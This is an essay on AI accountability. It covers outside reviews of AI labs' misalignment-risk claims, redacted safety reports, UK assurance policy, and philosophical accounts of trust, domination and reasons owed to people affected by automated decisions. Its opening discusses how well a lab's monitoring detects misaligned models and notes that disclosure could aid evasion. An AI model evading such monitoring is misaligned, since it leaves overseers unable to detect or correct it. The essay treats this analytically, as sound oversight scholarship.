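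In October 2026 METR reviewed another Anthropic claim, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

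Anthropic and METR therefore roughly agreed about the danger and disagreed about the evidence. The review gave little cause for worry about harm from the models of July 2026, but its findings mattered to anyone deciding whether to rely on Anthropic's methods for the next, more capable model. The review shows that a claim can be probably true and still poorly assured, but it does not by itself establish a separate ground for assurance, because someone who wants only to minimise harm would also want to know whether those methods are reliable.

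The White House is now encouraging more outside checks. According to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may hire auditors before those standards are set. Until then, an auditor could confirm that a company had a safety team, but would have to use her own judgement about whether its controls were adequate. The arrangement's value to outsiders will also depend on whether the auditors report to the government, the public or only the companies that pay them.

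Anthropic and OpenAI have been more specific about publication. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its employees, and compared them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Each also works within an agreed scope, so a favourable report is no evidence about the parts of OpenAI outside that scope.

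Redactions can be reasonable, since a full account of how a company monitors its models might help someone evade the monitoring. They also mean that people receive different amounts of assurance. In its October review, METR said that examples missing from the public version of Anthropic's report had led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR's staff could examine those examples. Other readers had to rely on METR's account, so how much the review assured them depended on whether they had good reason to trust METR.

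## Trust

Readers of an audit need some trust in the auditor, but governments often treat trust in AI as a purpose of accountability in its own right, because they expect people to use AI more if they trust it.

### Trusting and relying

A person can rely on someone without trusting them. Annette Baier (1986), in *Trust and Antitrust*, gives the example of Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock. If Kant had slept in one day, they would have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. For Baier, trusting someone means depending on their good will, accepting that they could do harm but not expecting them to. A shopper can rely on a shopkeeper's wish for profit to keep poisoned food off the shelves, and also trust him to care whether his customers fall ill.

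Baier analyses trust as a three-part relation in which one person trusts another with something she cares about, and the other has some discretion in looking after it. A claimant who trusts the officials at the benefits office trusts them with her income. She can't trust the office's software in the same sense, because it has no good will towards her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers would agree that it makes sense to talk of trusting robots only if such trust shares important features with trust between people.

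"Trust in AI" is therefore mostly confident reliance on software, perhaps mixed with trust in the people who build, choose and check it. Reliance and trust require different evidence. A low error rate is a good reason to rely on the income estimates. To trust the officials, the claimant would also want to know what they do when an estimate looks odd and no rule covers the case.

### More trust or better-placed trust

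People's trust in an office may not match how trustworthy it is. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, a collection of excerpts from her BBC Reith Lectures, Onora O'Neill (2002) warns against "a blind rush to place more trust". She wants people to trust those who are trustworthy and no one else.

Suppose benefits offices can choose among 100 AI products, half of which deserve trust (these figures are invented). The offices can't tell which, so they trust 50 at random. The table compares the effects of an advertising campaign with those of an accurate audit. A correct judgement means trusting a product that deserves it or refusing one that doesn't.

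| | Good products trusted | Bad products trusted | Total trusted | Correct judgements |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| At first | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50 |
| After the campaign | 40 | 40 | 80 | 50 |
| After the audit | 45 | 5 | 50 | 90 |

The campaign produces far more trust but doesn't help buyers tell good products from bad ones. With the audit, buyers make nearly twice as many correct judgements, but their trust doesn't increase. If most of the products had been bad, a good audit would probably have lowered trust.

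A poll that asked buyers how much they trusted AI would therefore make the campaign look like the better policy. O'Neill also distrusts such polls because people have to average different judgments to answer them. Someone might trust her doctor to treat a sore throat but not a heart attack, for example. People also tell pollsters that they don't trust the police, then call the police when there is trouble. In later work, O'Neill adds that polls of general attitudes are useful to anyone who wants to influence those attitudes, but offer little help to people deciding whom to trust.

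### From confidence to growth

The UK government wants accountability to increase trust in AI because it wants more adoption. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), argues that assurance can increase confidence in AI systems, and that confidence supports adoption and, through it, economic growth. The department's statement to Parliament, *Roadmap to trusted third-party AI assurance* (2025), also presents a strong assurance market as a way to increase trust and drive growth.

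According to the roadmap, the UK's assurance market has more than 524 companies, which employ about 12,500 people. The roadmap puts the market's gross value added (what a sector produces minus what it buys to produce it) at £1.01 billion in 2024 and says this could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035, which would require growth of about 30% a year. *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, an announcement from BCS, the professional body for IT, repeats the forecast but also quotes an industry representative who expects the market to grow sixfold in a decade, or about 20% a year.

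Neither figure is evidence for the chain. DSIT's forecast holds only if the country removes the barriers to adopting AI, so it estimates what assurance firms could earn if adoption rises and can't show that assurance makes adoption rise. It also measures the size of the assurance industry, not what assurance adds to the rest of the economy.

There is some survey evidence that accountability raises confidence. The Engineering Council reports a BCS survey in which 75% of respondents said they would trust an IT professional more if that person appeared on a public register and answered to a code of conduct. But respondents were predicting their own reactions, and the figure doesn't show how much their trust would rise or whether they would act differently. The question was also about people, so the result may not extend to software. BCS had an interest in the result, which it used to call for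 registration in all public sector technology roles.

Researchers on trust in AI had paid little attention to the link between accountability and trust by 2024. *Trust in AI* (Afroogh, Akbari and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 329 papers and classed only five under trust and accountability, compared with 53 under explanation and transparency. An experiment could test whether audits help people to place trust well by giving participants a good system and a bad one, with and without an honest audit of each. If audits do help, participants who see them should rely more on the good system and less on the bad one than participants who don't. An experiment that used only a good system could not show whether audits improve people's judgement or just increase their trust in any system, as an advertisement might.

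Afroogh and colleagues find support for the claim that confidence raises adoption. They call trust a driver of AI use and cite medical imaging, where a lack of trust among doctors and patients has held the technology back, along with regulatory and legal problems. But they also quote a definition of trust as, among other things, "the willingness of people to accept AI". Under that definition, the finding that people who trust AI are readier to adopt it is nearly a tautology. Some people may also come to trust a tool because they have used it, in which case adoption raises confidence.

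People also use systems they don't trust. A claimant who needs income support has to deal with the office's software whatever she thinks of it, and O'Neill points out that where people have no choice, their behaviour is poor evidence of either trust or mistrust. Companies, meanwhile, may buy assurance for reasons that have little to do with public confidence, since an audit can win a supplier an order by satisfying a contract even if nobody feels more confident. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), a statement from the technology industry's trade association, reports that investors now ask for assurance evidence before they invest, that insurers consider it when they decide on cover, and that buyers are starting to write AI governance into contracts.

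Finally, adoption raises growth only if the adopted systems work. An office that buys a useless income checker raises the adoption figures without helping the economy. The chain therefore depends on the quality of assurance, which DSIT admits is unclear. It notes that no existing certificate of competence in AI assurance comes from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body. It also cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could lead to harm. If bad audits made buyers more confident, adoption could rise while productivity fell.

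DSIT decided to improve quality by building a profession. It judged that the market was still too immature for certifying audit processes or accreditation to help much, partly because certifying a process might suggest a consensus that experts haven't reached. It promised a consortium to prepare a code of ethics and a skills framework, and £11 million for new assurance methods.

The consortium started work in June 2026, led by BCS for an initial term of one year. In September, according to techUK's *One year on* (2026), members were still working on the code, the skills framework and a map of the information that assurance providers need from developers. The National Physical Laboratory had launched a Centre for AI Measurement to develop common ways of testing systems. DSIT had planned to open the £11 million fund to applicants in spring 2026. The OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund*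 (2026) listed the fund as active in July, but in September techUK was still inviting discussion of what it should prioritise "as it opens for applications". The code will be voluntary, and techUK conceded in its June statement that the profession needed to deliver assurance credibly does not yet exist. It is too early to look for any effect on public confidence, let alone on growth.

### The placebo audit

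If the purpose of an audit is to raise trust, a sham audit that raises trust is fully justified. Suppose a benefits office pays £5,000 for a seal of approval from a firm with an impressive name that never looks at the software and passes every client. Claimants see the seal on the office's website and feel reassured, and more of them apply. A real audit would cost £100,000 and reassure them just as much. On this view, the office would be foolish to pay for the real audit.

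A defender of trust could reply that people will eventually find out, and that the scandal will destroy more trust than the seal created. That is often true, but the objection would not apply to a firm discreet enough to avoid exposure. She could also object that the seal leads people to rely on bad software. But this office's software might be good. The seal would then help people who had stayed away out of unfounded suspicion to get money they were entitled to, but they would still have no good reason for their confidence.

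The audit's seal is no evidence that the software is good, because bad software would have received it too. Leaving the software unchanged is not in itself a fault, since an honest audit of good software would do the same.

Baier's work also suggests a moral objection. She argues that a trust relationship is bad to the extent that either side relies on something in the other that would weaken if the other knew it was being relied on. The office relies on claimants' ignorance of how the firm works, and would lose their trust if they learned the truth. If it had commissioned a real audit, it could tell them why it expected them to be reassured. Baier does not present this as the only test of trust, and she allows for some secrecy. Citizens can trust intelligence officers while knowing that the officers keep things from them. Redactions in a safety report may be acceptable for a similar reason,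 as long as readers know about them.

The obvious fix is to aim for warranted trust, meaning trust based on good evidence that it is deserved. techUK appears to have this in mind when it calls assurance "the infrastructure of justified trust". This excludes the seal, but it may also mean that trust is no longer a separate aim, since assurance is already meant to provide good evidence. Once an auditor has given accurate evidence to the people who need it, there may be nothing more to aim for.

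One remaining task is to get people to believe the evidence. If eligible claimants avoid an accurate office because they remember an old scandal, an audit report they never read won't bring them back. Someone who aims at warranted trust therefore has to care who the auditor is and how she presents her findings. DSIT observes that, for the public, the organisation providing the assurance matters as much as the process. But winning these claimants' trust matters because they would then get the money they are due, so trust is valuable here only as a means.

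Trust also extends to matters that no audit covers. O'Neill remarks that people who have guarantees or proofs don't need to trust. An auditor can confirm last year's error rate but can't guarantee how next year's managers will treat a case that nobody foresaw. A claimant who depends on their discretion needs some reason to think well of their competence and motives. Baier's *Trust* describes people who trust as believing in both. The claimant still needs evidence to place her trust well, and she might learn more from how the office behaved the last time it discovered a mistake than from its error rate.

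Trust might also be worth having for its own sake. Baier thinks a married couple may value their mutual trust in this way. That is less plausible for a claimant who hears from the office twice a year and wants the right payment on the right day. If she could rely on getting it, she might not care whether anyone there wished her well.

### Whether scrutiny damages trust

The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* that much real auditing works rather like the seal. Auditors often examine an organisation's control systems and paperwork instead of its work, and organisations learn to make themselves easy to audit. According to an article in The Independent that sets out this view, governments that had handed public services to separate agencies could keep central control by auditing outputs such as exam results and patient numbers. The audits also offered a "comforting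 illusion" that people could understand and manage risks that may be beyond control. Power's phrases spread well beyond accounting, as Maltby acknowledges in her critique of him, *There is no such thing as audit society*.

Power complains partly that audits reassure people too easily. O'Neill argues that accountability can also make people less trusting, by changing how professionals work. Regimes meant to make professionals answer to the public mostly make them answer to regulators and funders, who judge them by whatever is easy to measure. Schools then have a reason to choose the easier exam, and hospitals to favour the operations that shorten waiting lists fastest. The public complains when it sees professionals serving their targets, though the regime rewards them for doing so. Openness can have a similar effect, because people who know that anyone may read a report or reference they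 write are tempted to make it bland or evasive.

A benefits office judged on how quickly it clears claims could refuse everyone whose documents are incomplete, instead of phoning to ask for the missing page. It would clear claims faster, but claimants would have good reason to trust it less.

The mechanism is plausible, but O'Neill has little evidence that it caused a general loss of trust. She points out that reports of mistrust grew in the same years as audit and inspection. But mistrust may have led governments to inspect more, and The Independent's account of the audit boom mentions a widespread belief that people already trusted professionals less. O'Neill also doubts that polls measure trust. She can fairly use the polls against reformers who promised that accountability would restore public trust, but they don't show that accountability reduced it.

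Her critics can also say that strangers can't trust each other without scrutiny. A patient may come to trust her doctor over years of conversation, but the claimant never meets the official who signs her refusal or the engineer who wrote the matching rule. *Trust in institutions and governance* (2020) holds that trust on a larger scale needs new or modified mechanisms, and recommends policies that make institutions more trustworthy and reliably signal this to the public.

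O'Neill attacks audits, but she agrees with some of this. She thinks people can trust strangers if they can check what the strangers tell them, but she objects to particular ways of checking. Under what she calls "intelligent accountability", institutions would have some freedom to govern themselves, and would report to independent people with the time and experience to judge their work. Experienced caseworkers from another region might read a sample of the benefits office's files and question the officials about them. They would notice when officials had not made phone calls, which the clearance figures don't show. But claimants would have to trust the caseworkers' judgement, and they would find it harder to compare offices without standard figures.

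Baier is warier of inspection itself. She calls trust "a fragile plant, which may not endure inspection of its roots", and suggests that people may be wiser not to test it until some distrust appears. If someone behaves well only because they fear penalties, Baier thinks that trust has declined into reliance on the threat. The claimant might accept that, but an official who acts only from fear has little reason to treat her well in cases that nobody will check.

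Baier admits that leaving trust untested is a risky bet on the justice of the system people live in. The bet is worse for some people than for others. *Trust in institutions and governance* argues that people, especially members of groups that have faced oppression, are justified in distrusting institutions that do nothing to make themselves trustworthy and to show it. An inspection can hardly make an office lose the trust of people who already have good reason to withhold it.

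## Governance and the control of power

A claimant who distrusts the benefits office still has to apply to it. Since she can't count on the officials' good will, she may want someone with the power to stop them. Many political philosophers think she has good reason to want this even if the officials treat everyone well, because power over other people needs control even when nobody misuses it.

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they can't do the same in return. He accepts that power can do good, for instance by protecting weak people from strong ones. But he argues that opaque AI systems would be a cause for concern even if everyone used them for justified aims, because the power of some people over others is in tension with individual liberty, equality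 between citizens and a community's control of its own affairs.

### A practice that constrains power

Johnson (2022), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making*, describes accountability as a social practice that exists to constrain power. She starts from Bovens's model, in which an actor answers to a forum, but sees a problem with actors who deny that they owe anyone an explanation. As she reads Bovens, both the actor and the forum must believe that the actor has an obligation to explain. A president who rejected that obligation would then not be accountable, and nobody could defy accountability.

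Her solution is to treat accountability as something people build up over time. Suppose residents ask a factory which chemicals it releases into their water, and the company refuses to answer because no law requires it to. If enough people keep asking, they can create an expectation that companies should answer, which lawmakers may later turn into a legal duty. A company that responds with a report on its charitable work dodges the question, but it also reinforces the idea that it owes the public a report.

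Johnson draws on the political scientist Andreas Schedler's view that accountability constrains power by threatening powerful people with sanctions, obliging them to act openly and forcing them to justify what they do. None of this works on an algorithm, which has no obligations and can't respond to a threat, so she wants forums to question the people who design and use algorithms.

A forum also needs norms to judge by. After a bridge collapses, investigators can ask whether a beam met manufacturing standards, whether the engineers calculated its dimensions correctly and whether someone allowed too much weight on the bridge. Johnson found few comparable norms for choosing training data or deciding when a model is accurate enough, though the EU has since written some into law in its AI Act.

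She says more about how accountability constrains power than about why power needs constraining. Like Schedler, she mostly writes about preventing and redressing *abuse*, which someone who only wants to minimise harm would also support. Defenders of accountability need a further argument to justify it where there is no abuse.

### The kind master

Republican political philosophers (unrelated to the American party) offer one justification for algorithmic accountability. They hold that a person is unfree if she lives under someone else's uncontrolled power, even if he never uses it. Hamilton's *Digital Domination* (2025) applies this idea to algorithms, drawing on the philosopher Philip Pettit. Pettit's best-known example is a slave whose kind master never interferes with him. The slave does as he likes, but only because his master lets him. For Pettit, freedom requires both open doors and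 "no doorkeeper who can close a door" with little difficulty or penalty.

Applied to automated decisions, the argument has five steps:

1. One person dominates another to the extent that he can interfere in her choices at will and with impunity.
2. Domination is objectionable in itself, even if the person with the power never uses it.
3. Automated decision systems can give the people who control them this kind of power.
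4. Accountability mechanisms can take away their impunity and limit what they can do at will.
5. There is therefore a reason to make these people accountable, whether or not they misuse their power.

Pettit uses "interfere" narrowly, to cover only more or less intentional attempts to make someone's choices worse. A train passenger who unknowingly takes a stranger's favourite seat does not interfere, and neither does software that misreads a payslip. The argument is therefore about what the office's managers could do on purpose, such as tightening the matching rule to save money at the end of the financial year.

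### Is it only insurance?

Critics of the claim that domination is objectionable in itself say that uncontrolled power matters only because its holder might use it. Hamilton points to Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer as philosophers who defend freedom as non-interference against the republicans. Someone with that view can still explain most of what is wrong with having a kind master. The master might change his mind, or die and leave the slave to a cruel heir. The slave probably also watches what he says to keep his master in a good mood, which is already a loss. If the example excluded all of this, the critic would find nothing to object to.

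On the critic's view, accountability is insurance against the abuse of power, and a forum is worth having for the same reason as a tribunal that might stop another Robodebt. The less likely the office's managers are to abuse their power, the less the forum is worth, and if there were no chance of abuse, it would be worth nothing. Lazar's own account of liberty is closer to this view than to Pettit's. He wants to protect people from wrongful interference and the *risk* of it, whereas republicans, as he describes them, want to eliminate its possibility.

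A republican can reply that it matters why the chance of harm is zero. If a court would stop the managers, they don't have uncontrolled power. If only their good character stops them, claimants receive their money because the managers choose to let them have it, and could do nothing if the managers chose otherwise. Republicans object to that dependence however reliable the managers are. Most people would refuse to become the property of someone with a perfect character, probably for some reason other than fear that he might mistreat them.

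The intuition about the slave may not carry over to a benefits office, because a slave has no legal standing in any part of his life, while the managers control one payment. No institution can remove every possibility of interference, since a few strong neighbours could always gang up on someone and the members of a tribunal could conspire with the managers. Republican theorists therefore do better to object to power that no institution is set up to check than to the mere possibility of interference. This version of the argument gives a reason for some check on the office even when the risk of abuse is negligible. It is little help in deciding how much to spend on the check, and the probability and size of the loss are still the best guide to that.

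### Who gains power from software

Hamilton reports an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that automation might *reduce* domination. The argument is that algorithms have no will of their own, so they can't dominate anybody. They also leave officials with less discretion, and they don't get hungry or moody and treat people worse as a result. A claimant who used to depend on an official's whims might well prefer the software.

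But someone has to decide what the software does. Suppose 200 officials each used to handle 500 of the office's 100,000 claims a year. A spiteful official could hurt at most 500 people a year, and a claimant who reapplied might get a kinder official. Whoever sets the matching rule can affect all 100,000. Lazar makes the same point about COMPAS, the tool that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. In the past, people could influence bail decisions across many American jurisdictions only through legislatures and courts. The head of the company that makes COMPAS could influence them by telling the engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness.

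Sparks and Jayaram accept some of this. They argue that if a bank uses an algorithm to decide on loans, citizens need equal influence over the bank's officials so that customers can challenge the results. They claim only that automation could reduce domination under the right conditions, and a working forum seems to be one of them.

Hamilton's examples are mostly about advertising and social media. He describes a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window because targeted adverts on his other devices might spoil the surprise. The man changes his behaviour because of what the advertisers could do. But he can avoid them easily, and they aren't trying to make his choices worse, so this is at most a very mild case of domination. The argument applies better where people have no alternative, as with a benefits office, or a lender whose credit score every other lender copies.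 Hamilton's argument is stronger on politics. He worries that companies and foreign actors could use platforms to influence elections, and that national governments would struggle to hold them to account.

Not every accountability mechanism controls power. New York lets an employer keep using a tool after publishing a bias audit with terrible results, which leaves the employer's power almost untouched. The forum needs controlling too, because a tribunal that could overturn decisions on a whim would itself hold arbitrary power. It needs rules and somebody who can check that it follows them. Parliament could also control power without accountability, by forbidding the office to use payroll data or giving claimants a choice of offices. The republican argument supports accountability only where such measures are unavailable or insufficient.

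The need to control power does give the woman at the office that is never wrong a complaint. The office refused her correctly, but nobody could have stopped it from refusing her for any reason it liked. A parliamentary committee with real powers over the office would resolve this complaint even if nobody ever wrote to her, so controlling the office's power does not by itself require the office to give her its reasons.

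### The people's business

Waldron bases accountability in government on whose business officials are conducting, rather than on a fear of what they might do. In some monarchies the realm belonged to the king, so a sheriff who neglected the people might have to answer to the king for it but owed the people no account. In a republic, the business of government belongs to the public. In a democracy, ordinary members of the public can also demand an account of it, as a client can from her estate agent. Officials who spend citizens' money and act in their name therefore owe them an account of even their "wisest and most impeccable behaviour".

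This goes further than the republican argument from domination, because citizens would be owed an account even if they had complete control over their officials. Waldron says he has no idea why modern republicans such as Pettit neglect the older and broader idea that government is public business.

He also puts the burden of explanation on the officials. An accountant can't tell a client to work out for herself what he has done with her taxes, and must explain complicated changes in a way she can follow, if possible. By the same reasoning, an office could not use the complexity of its software as an excuse. If nobody there can explain how the office decides claims, its officials have taken on public business in a way that stops them from accounting for it.

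In a 2015 review of Waldron for Jotwell, Edward Rubin applies the argument to *United States v. Richardson* (1974). The US Constitution requires the government to publish regular accounts of public money, and a taxpayer sued because the CIA's spending was secret. The Supreme Court held that he could not sue because he shared his grievance with every other member of the public. Rubin thinks Waldron's argument shows why the decision was wrong. The taxpayer could not show that the secrecy had harmed him in particular, but it was his money as much as anyone's, and Waldron holds that officials owe an account to citizens individually as well as to the people as a whole.

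The argument covers some private companies. The firm that sells software to the benefits office is helping to conduct public business, so it answers to the public through the office, the ministry and parliament. The argument does not cover a bank that uses an algorithm to decide whom to lend its own money to, because the bank acts for its shareholders and a loan applicant is not its principal. Waldron warns that collecting customer feedback does not make a business accountable, since the business decides for itself what to do with the feedback.

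The agency argument does not extend to companies merely because they depend on laws the public made, such as limited liability. Marriages and chess clubs also depend on laws the public made, and nobody thinks they conduct public business. If the bank owes its applicants an account, the reason has to be something other than agency, such as its power over them.

### Those who delegate and those affected

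In 2005, the political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane, whose definition of accountability Johnson quotes, distinguished powerful people's accountability to those who *delegated* power to them from their accountability to those whom their decisions *affect*. They found that the World Bank did well on the first and badly on the second. Waldron's argument supports accountability to those who delegate power, and the argument from domination supports accountability to those affected.

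The two groups can want opposite things. A ministry short of money may welcome software that rejects every doubtful claim. The office may treat casual workers worse as the ministry holds it to account more effectively for its spending on benefits. So more accountability of one kind can leave people more exposed to power they don't control.

Most benefits claimants are also voters, so they are both subject to officials' decisions and among the citizens to whom officials answer. Foreign students in the United States are subject to officials' decisions but cannot vote. In March 2025 the State Department announced "Catch and Revoke", a policy of using an AI tool to review students' social media accounts for signs of support for terrorist groups. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, cites a report of 1,400 visa revocations in the first month and a half, and notes that the government gave the students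 no evidence. Waldron's argument entitles American citizens to ask what their officials are doing to these students, because citizens may hold officials to account for how they treat other people. It gives the students no claim of their own, but the argument from domination does, because officials can upend their lives and the students have no vote.

Being affected by a decision can't be enough to make someone owed accountability for it, though. A burglar is greatly affected by how well the police investigate, and a landlord by whether his tenants receive their benefits. The argument from domination limits the group owed accountability to people whose choices someone else can worsen at will, which includes the students and the claimants but probably not the landlord.

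### Explanations that people can use

If accountability is meant to control power, explanations have to help people control it. Lazar thinks that whether an explanation is good depends on what the audience wants to do with it. For example, someone who wants to build the same Lego castle as a friend needs to know how the friend built it. Citizens need to judge whether those who govern them have the authority to do so and are following proper procedures. He therefore sets a publicity requirement, under which reasonably competent members of a community must be able to make that judgement for themselves. So explanations are owed to the whole political community, whereas other philosophers, such as Reuben Binns, start from what is owed to the person a decision is about.

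Pamuk argues that two popular kinds of explanation fail to give citizens control. One is the *counterfactual explanation*, which tells someone what would have changed the result. The benefits office might write that the claimant would have qualified if she had earned £40 a week less. In one way this gives her more power, because she can now get the money by cutting her hours. But she still can't tell whether the rule makes sense, and the office now influences how much she works. The designers also influence her by choosing which of many possible changes to mention. Pamuk imagines a child protection system that tells parents to move house or give up alcohol if they want to keep their child, which would leave them little choice but to obey advice they could not question.

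Human officials give advice like this too. Pamuk replies that people can at least argue with a caseworker, whose advice is also more likely to make sense to them. The office could let people argue by adding an appeal, so her objection is strongest where people get only a counterfactual explanation.

*Transparency* means disclosing how the system works, often using techniques that estimate how much each input contributed to a result. Claimants can rarely interpret this material, and many officials can't either. They turn to experts, who often work for the companies that built the systems and have interests of their own. These experts decide what to simplify or leave out, yet they are unelected and hard to dismiss. Transparency lets experts find errors and bias, and Pamuk doesn't oppose it, but she thinks that without other checks it mainly empowers the experts.

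She proposes a *system-level justification* instead. Officials would explain publicly what a system is for, why it has one target rather than another, how well it performs, and who gains or loses from it. Citizens would judge the answers by political standards they choose themselves, as a principal judges her agent in Waldron's account.

Pamuk's main example is the algorithm that the UK government used in 2020 to predict A-level grades after the pandemic forced it to cancel exams. Almost 40% of students received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. With a counterfactual explanation, each of them would have been told to do better at school. Pamuk considers the government's explanation of its aims more useful. The government wanted to limit grade inflation and keep results close to past averages, and people could connect those aims to the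 losses at state schools. After protests, the government abandoned the algorithm's grades, and the head of the exams regulator and the education department's top civil servant left their posts.

The case doesn't show how much the justification contributed to the protests. Students already knew what grades their teachers had predicted, and might have protested just as strongly without hearing about grade inflation. The case also involved serious harm, so it can't show that accountability matters when nobody is harmed. Pamuk also uses it to criticise Lazar. The algorithm was properly authorised, followed rules and did not discriminate on any legally protected ground, so she thinks it met his standards even though the public judged it unfair. Lazar could answer that his standards are meant to protect equality between citizens, which an algorithm that favoured private schools arguably undermined.

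System-level justifications don't remove the need for experts either. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has been unusually open about a tool that helps staff decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. Researchers who studied it still disagree about whether it is biased against Black families. Pamuk blames the lack of a public debate about the county's goals. Such a debate could settle how many needless investigations the county should accept to avoid missing a child in danger, but citizens would still depend on experts to determine how many the tool causes. They could, however, choose experts who did not work for the county.

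### Legitimacy and recognition

People may also reject a system that works well if they don't accept its controllers' right to run it. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, thinks this is likely to happen with AI, as it did with social media. Platforms let far more people speak to a wide audience, but the public still asked why a few companies should set the rules. Abiri sees the same problem in AI, where the companies that build the most capable models write the rules for what those models will say to people all over the world.

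Meta responded to such complaints by setting up an Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about posts and publishes its reasons, much like a court. Abiri thinks a board like this can make the way a company uses its power more acceptable, but can't justify the company having that power. He recommends that institutions people already recognise, such as legislatures and regulators, adopt the most important rules for AI. The rules should be in plain language, and people should be able to have decisions impartially reviewed.

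Abiri uses "legitimacy" in a sociological sense, to mean a widespread belief, which can be mistaken, that power is exercised rightfully. He cites a study in China which found that putting a policy into legal form made people see it as more legitimate, even when the policy was censorship of online speech. If accountability aimed only at this belief, a convincing show of legality would be enough, and accountability would have the same flaw as the placebo audit. Abiri calls this danger "legitimacy-washing". His recommendations are better as ways to control power than as ways to win acceptance, because an impartial reviewer who can reverse a decision restrains a company whether or not the public is impressed.

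### When procedures pile up

Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that American attempts to control expert agencies have made government harder to understand. Agencies need expertise to deal with complicated technology, but judges, legislators and voters can't easily follow what experts do. Since the railway regulators of the 1880s, the law has compensated by requiring records, reasons and disclosure. Each requirement made particular decisions easier to review, but together they made the whole system slower and harder to understand. The government recently took three years to change one number in its air quality standard for fine particles. Officials processed 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page introduction to a statement that the law describes as concise.

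Caputo reads recent Supreme Court decisions as attempts to make power easier to trace. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (June 2026), the Court ended Congress's long-standing ability to protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. Voters can now more easily tell whom to blame for what an agency does. Caputo objects that such simplification deprives the government of expertise. A republican might add that it gives one person more power over the agencies and removes a check on how he uses it.

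Federal agencies have reported more than 3,600 uses of AI. Caputo would require them to keep a dossier on the purpose, testing and monitoring of each system that contributes to an official action. If an update changed a system enough to amend the rule it applies, the agency would have to go through a new legal process. At the benefits office, an update that treated irregular wages differently might require this. Courts would defer to agencies based on whether they had audited their AI against set standards, rather than on their expertise.

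Caputo also hopes that courts and citizens will use AI to read long official records and find the assumptions that matter. A charity that advises claimants could then question a technical report without hiring a statistician. That would reduce the dependence on experts that worries Pamuk, but the charity would depend instead on the AI model and the company that trained it. Caputo is uncertain whether the technology or the politics will make his plan possible.

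### Does accountability strengthen the administrators?

Heidelberg would expect measures like Caputo's to make matters worse. In a chapter where he calls accountability a tool of bureaucracy, he argues that giving the public more chances to object does not help. He once thought otherwise, and tried in an essay to build contestation and non-domination into the idea of accountability.

He now thinks that administrators treat every objection as information about how to improve their procedures. Suppose casual workers complain that the benefits office misjudges their wages. The office adds a field to the form, adjusts the software and records that it has consulted the public. By the next year, its system is more complex and harder for outsiders to challenge.

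Experts also have an advantage whenever they explain themselves. Heidelberg imagines a health official who recommends closing schools and shops to slow an epidemic. She presents her evidence clearly, but most people can't interpret it and some dispute it. She soon tries to win the argument with advertisements and the support of other experts. She seemed to be answering to the public, but now she is campaigning to persuade it. Heidelberg argues that nobody is really in control, because officials point to the evidence and "the public" is only an abstraction.

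Some of this is persuasive. Caputo's air quality example shows procedures growing roughly as Heidelberg describes, and Pamuk's experts gain power from a policy meant to empower citizens. But Heidelberg has defined modern accountability as control through rules that administrators design in advance, and much of his conclusion follows from that definition. Waldron's principal doesn't have to accept criteria that her agent has written. Waldron also doesn't need "the public" to act as one body, since individuals, minorities and local groups can each demand an account.

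Objections can stop a system rather than improve its procedures. British students got rid of the grading algorithm, and the Dutch organisations that challenged SyRI persuaded a court to strike down its legal basis. Heidelberg could answer that officials will design the next system more carefully. But if they do so because they know outsiders can stop them, outsiders have some control over them. Without any forum, officials would keep their power and claimants would have even less than they have now.

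His criticism does apply to forums that can only suggest improvements. If the benefits office invited comments on its software after signing a ten-year contract, claimants could help improve the system but could not refuse it.

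## Reasons owed to the people decided about

A parliamentary committee could keep a benefits office under control without anyone explaining a refusal to the claimant. She might object that it was her claim, so the officials should have told her why they refused it and listened to her answer. Some lawyers and philosophers think her objection would be reasonable even if the refusal was correct. But many arguments for giving explanations depend on the chance that the decision was wrong.

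### Being treated as an object

In *Reasoned Administration*, Mashaw (2007) asks why officials should explain themselves to people who have no power over them. An official has a motive to give reasons to her manager, a minister or a judge, because they can penalise her if she doesn't. They may also want her to give reasons to claimants, who can then report her mistakes. On this account, claimants get reasons because it helps the official's superiors to supervise her. If an office never made mistakes, claimants would have nothing to report, so it could stop giving them reasons.

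Mashaw finds that courts and legal scholars in the United States and Europe mostly justify giving reasons by its usefulness. When the US Supreme Court required hearings before welfare was cut off, it said that officials should state their reasons to show that they had relied only on the legal rules and the evidence from the hearing. Under the later test in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the case for a safeguard depends largely on how much it improves accuracy. In *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication*, Mashaw complains that the Court concentrated on technique and neglected the values behind due process.

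Mashaw holds that officials who exercise authority without giving reasons treat a person as a "mere object of the law or political power". People can understand and judge reasons, and officials who ignore this use them as a means to the state's purposes. If Mashaw is right, officials owe people reasons as a matter of respect, whether or not the reasons improve any decision.

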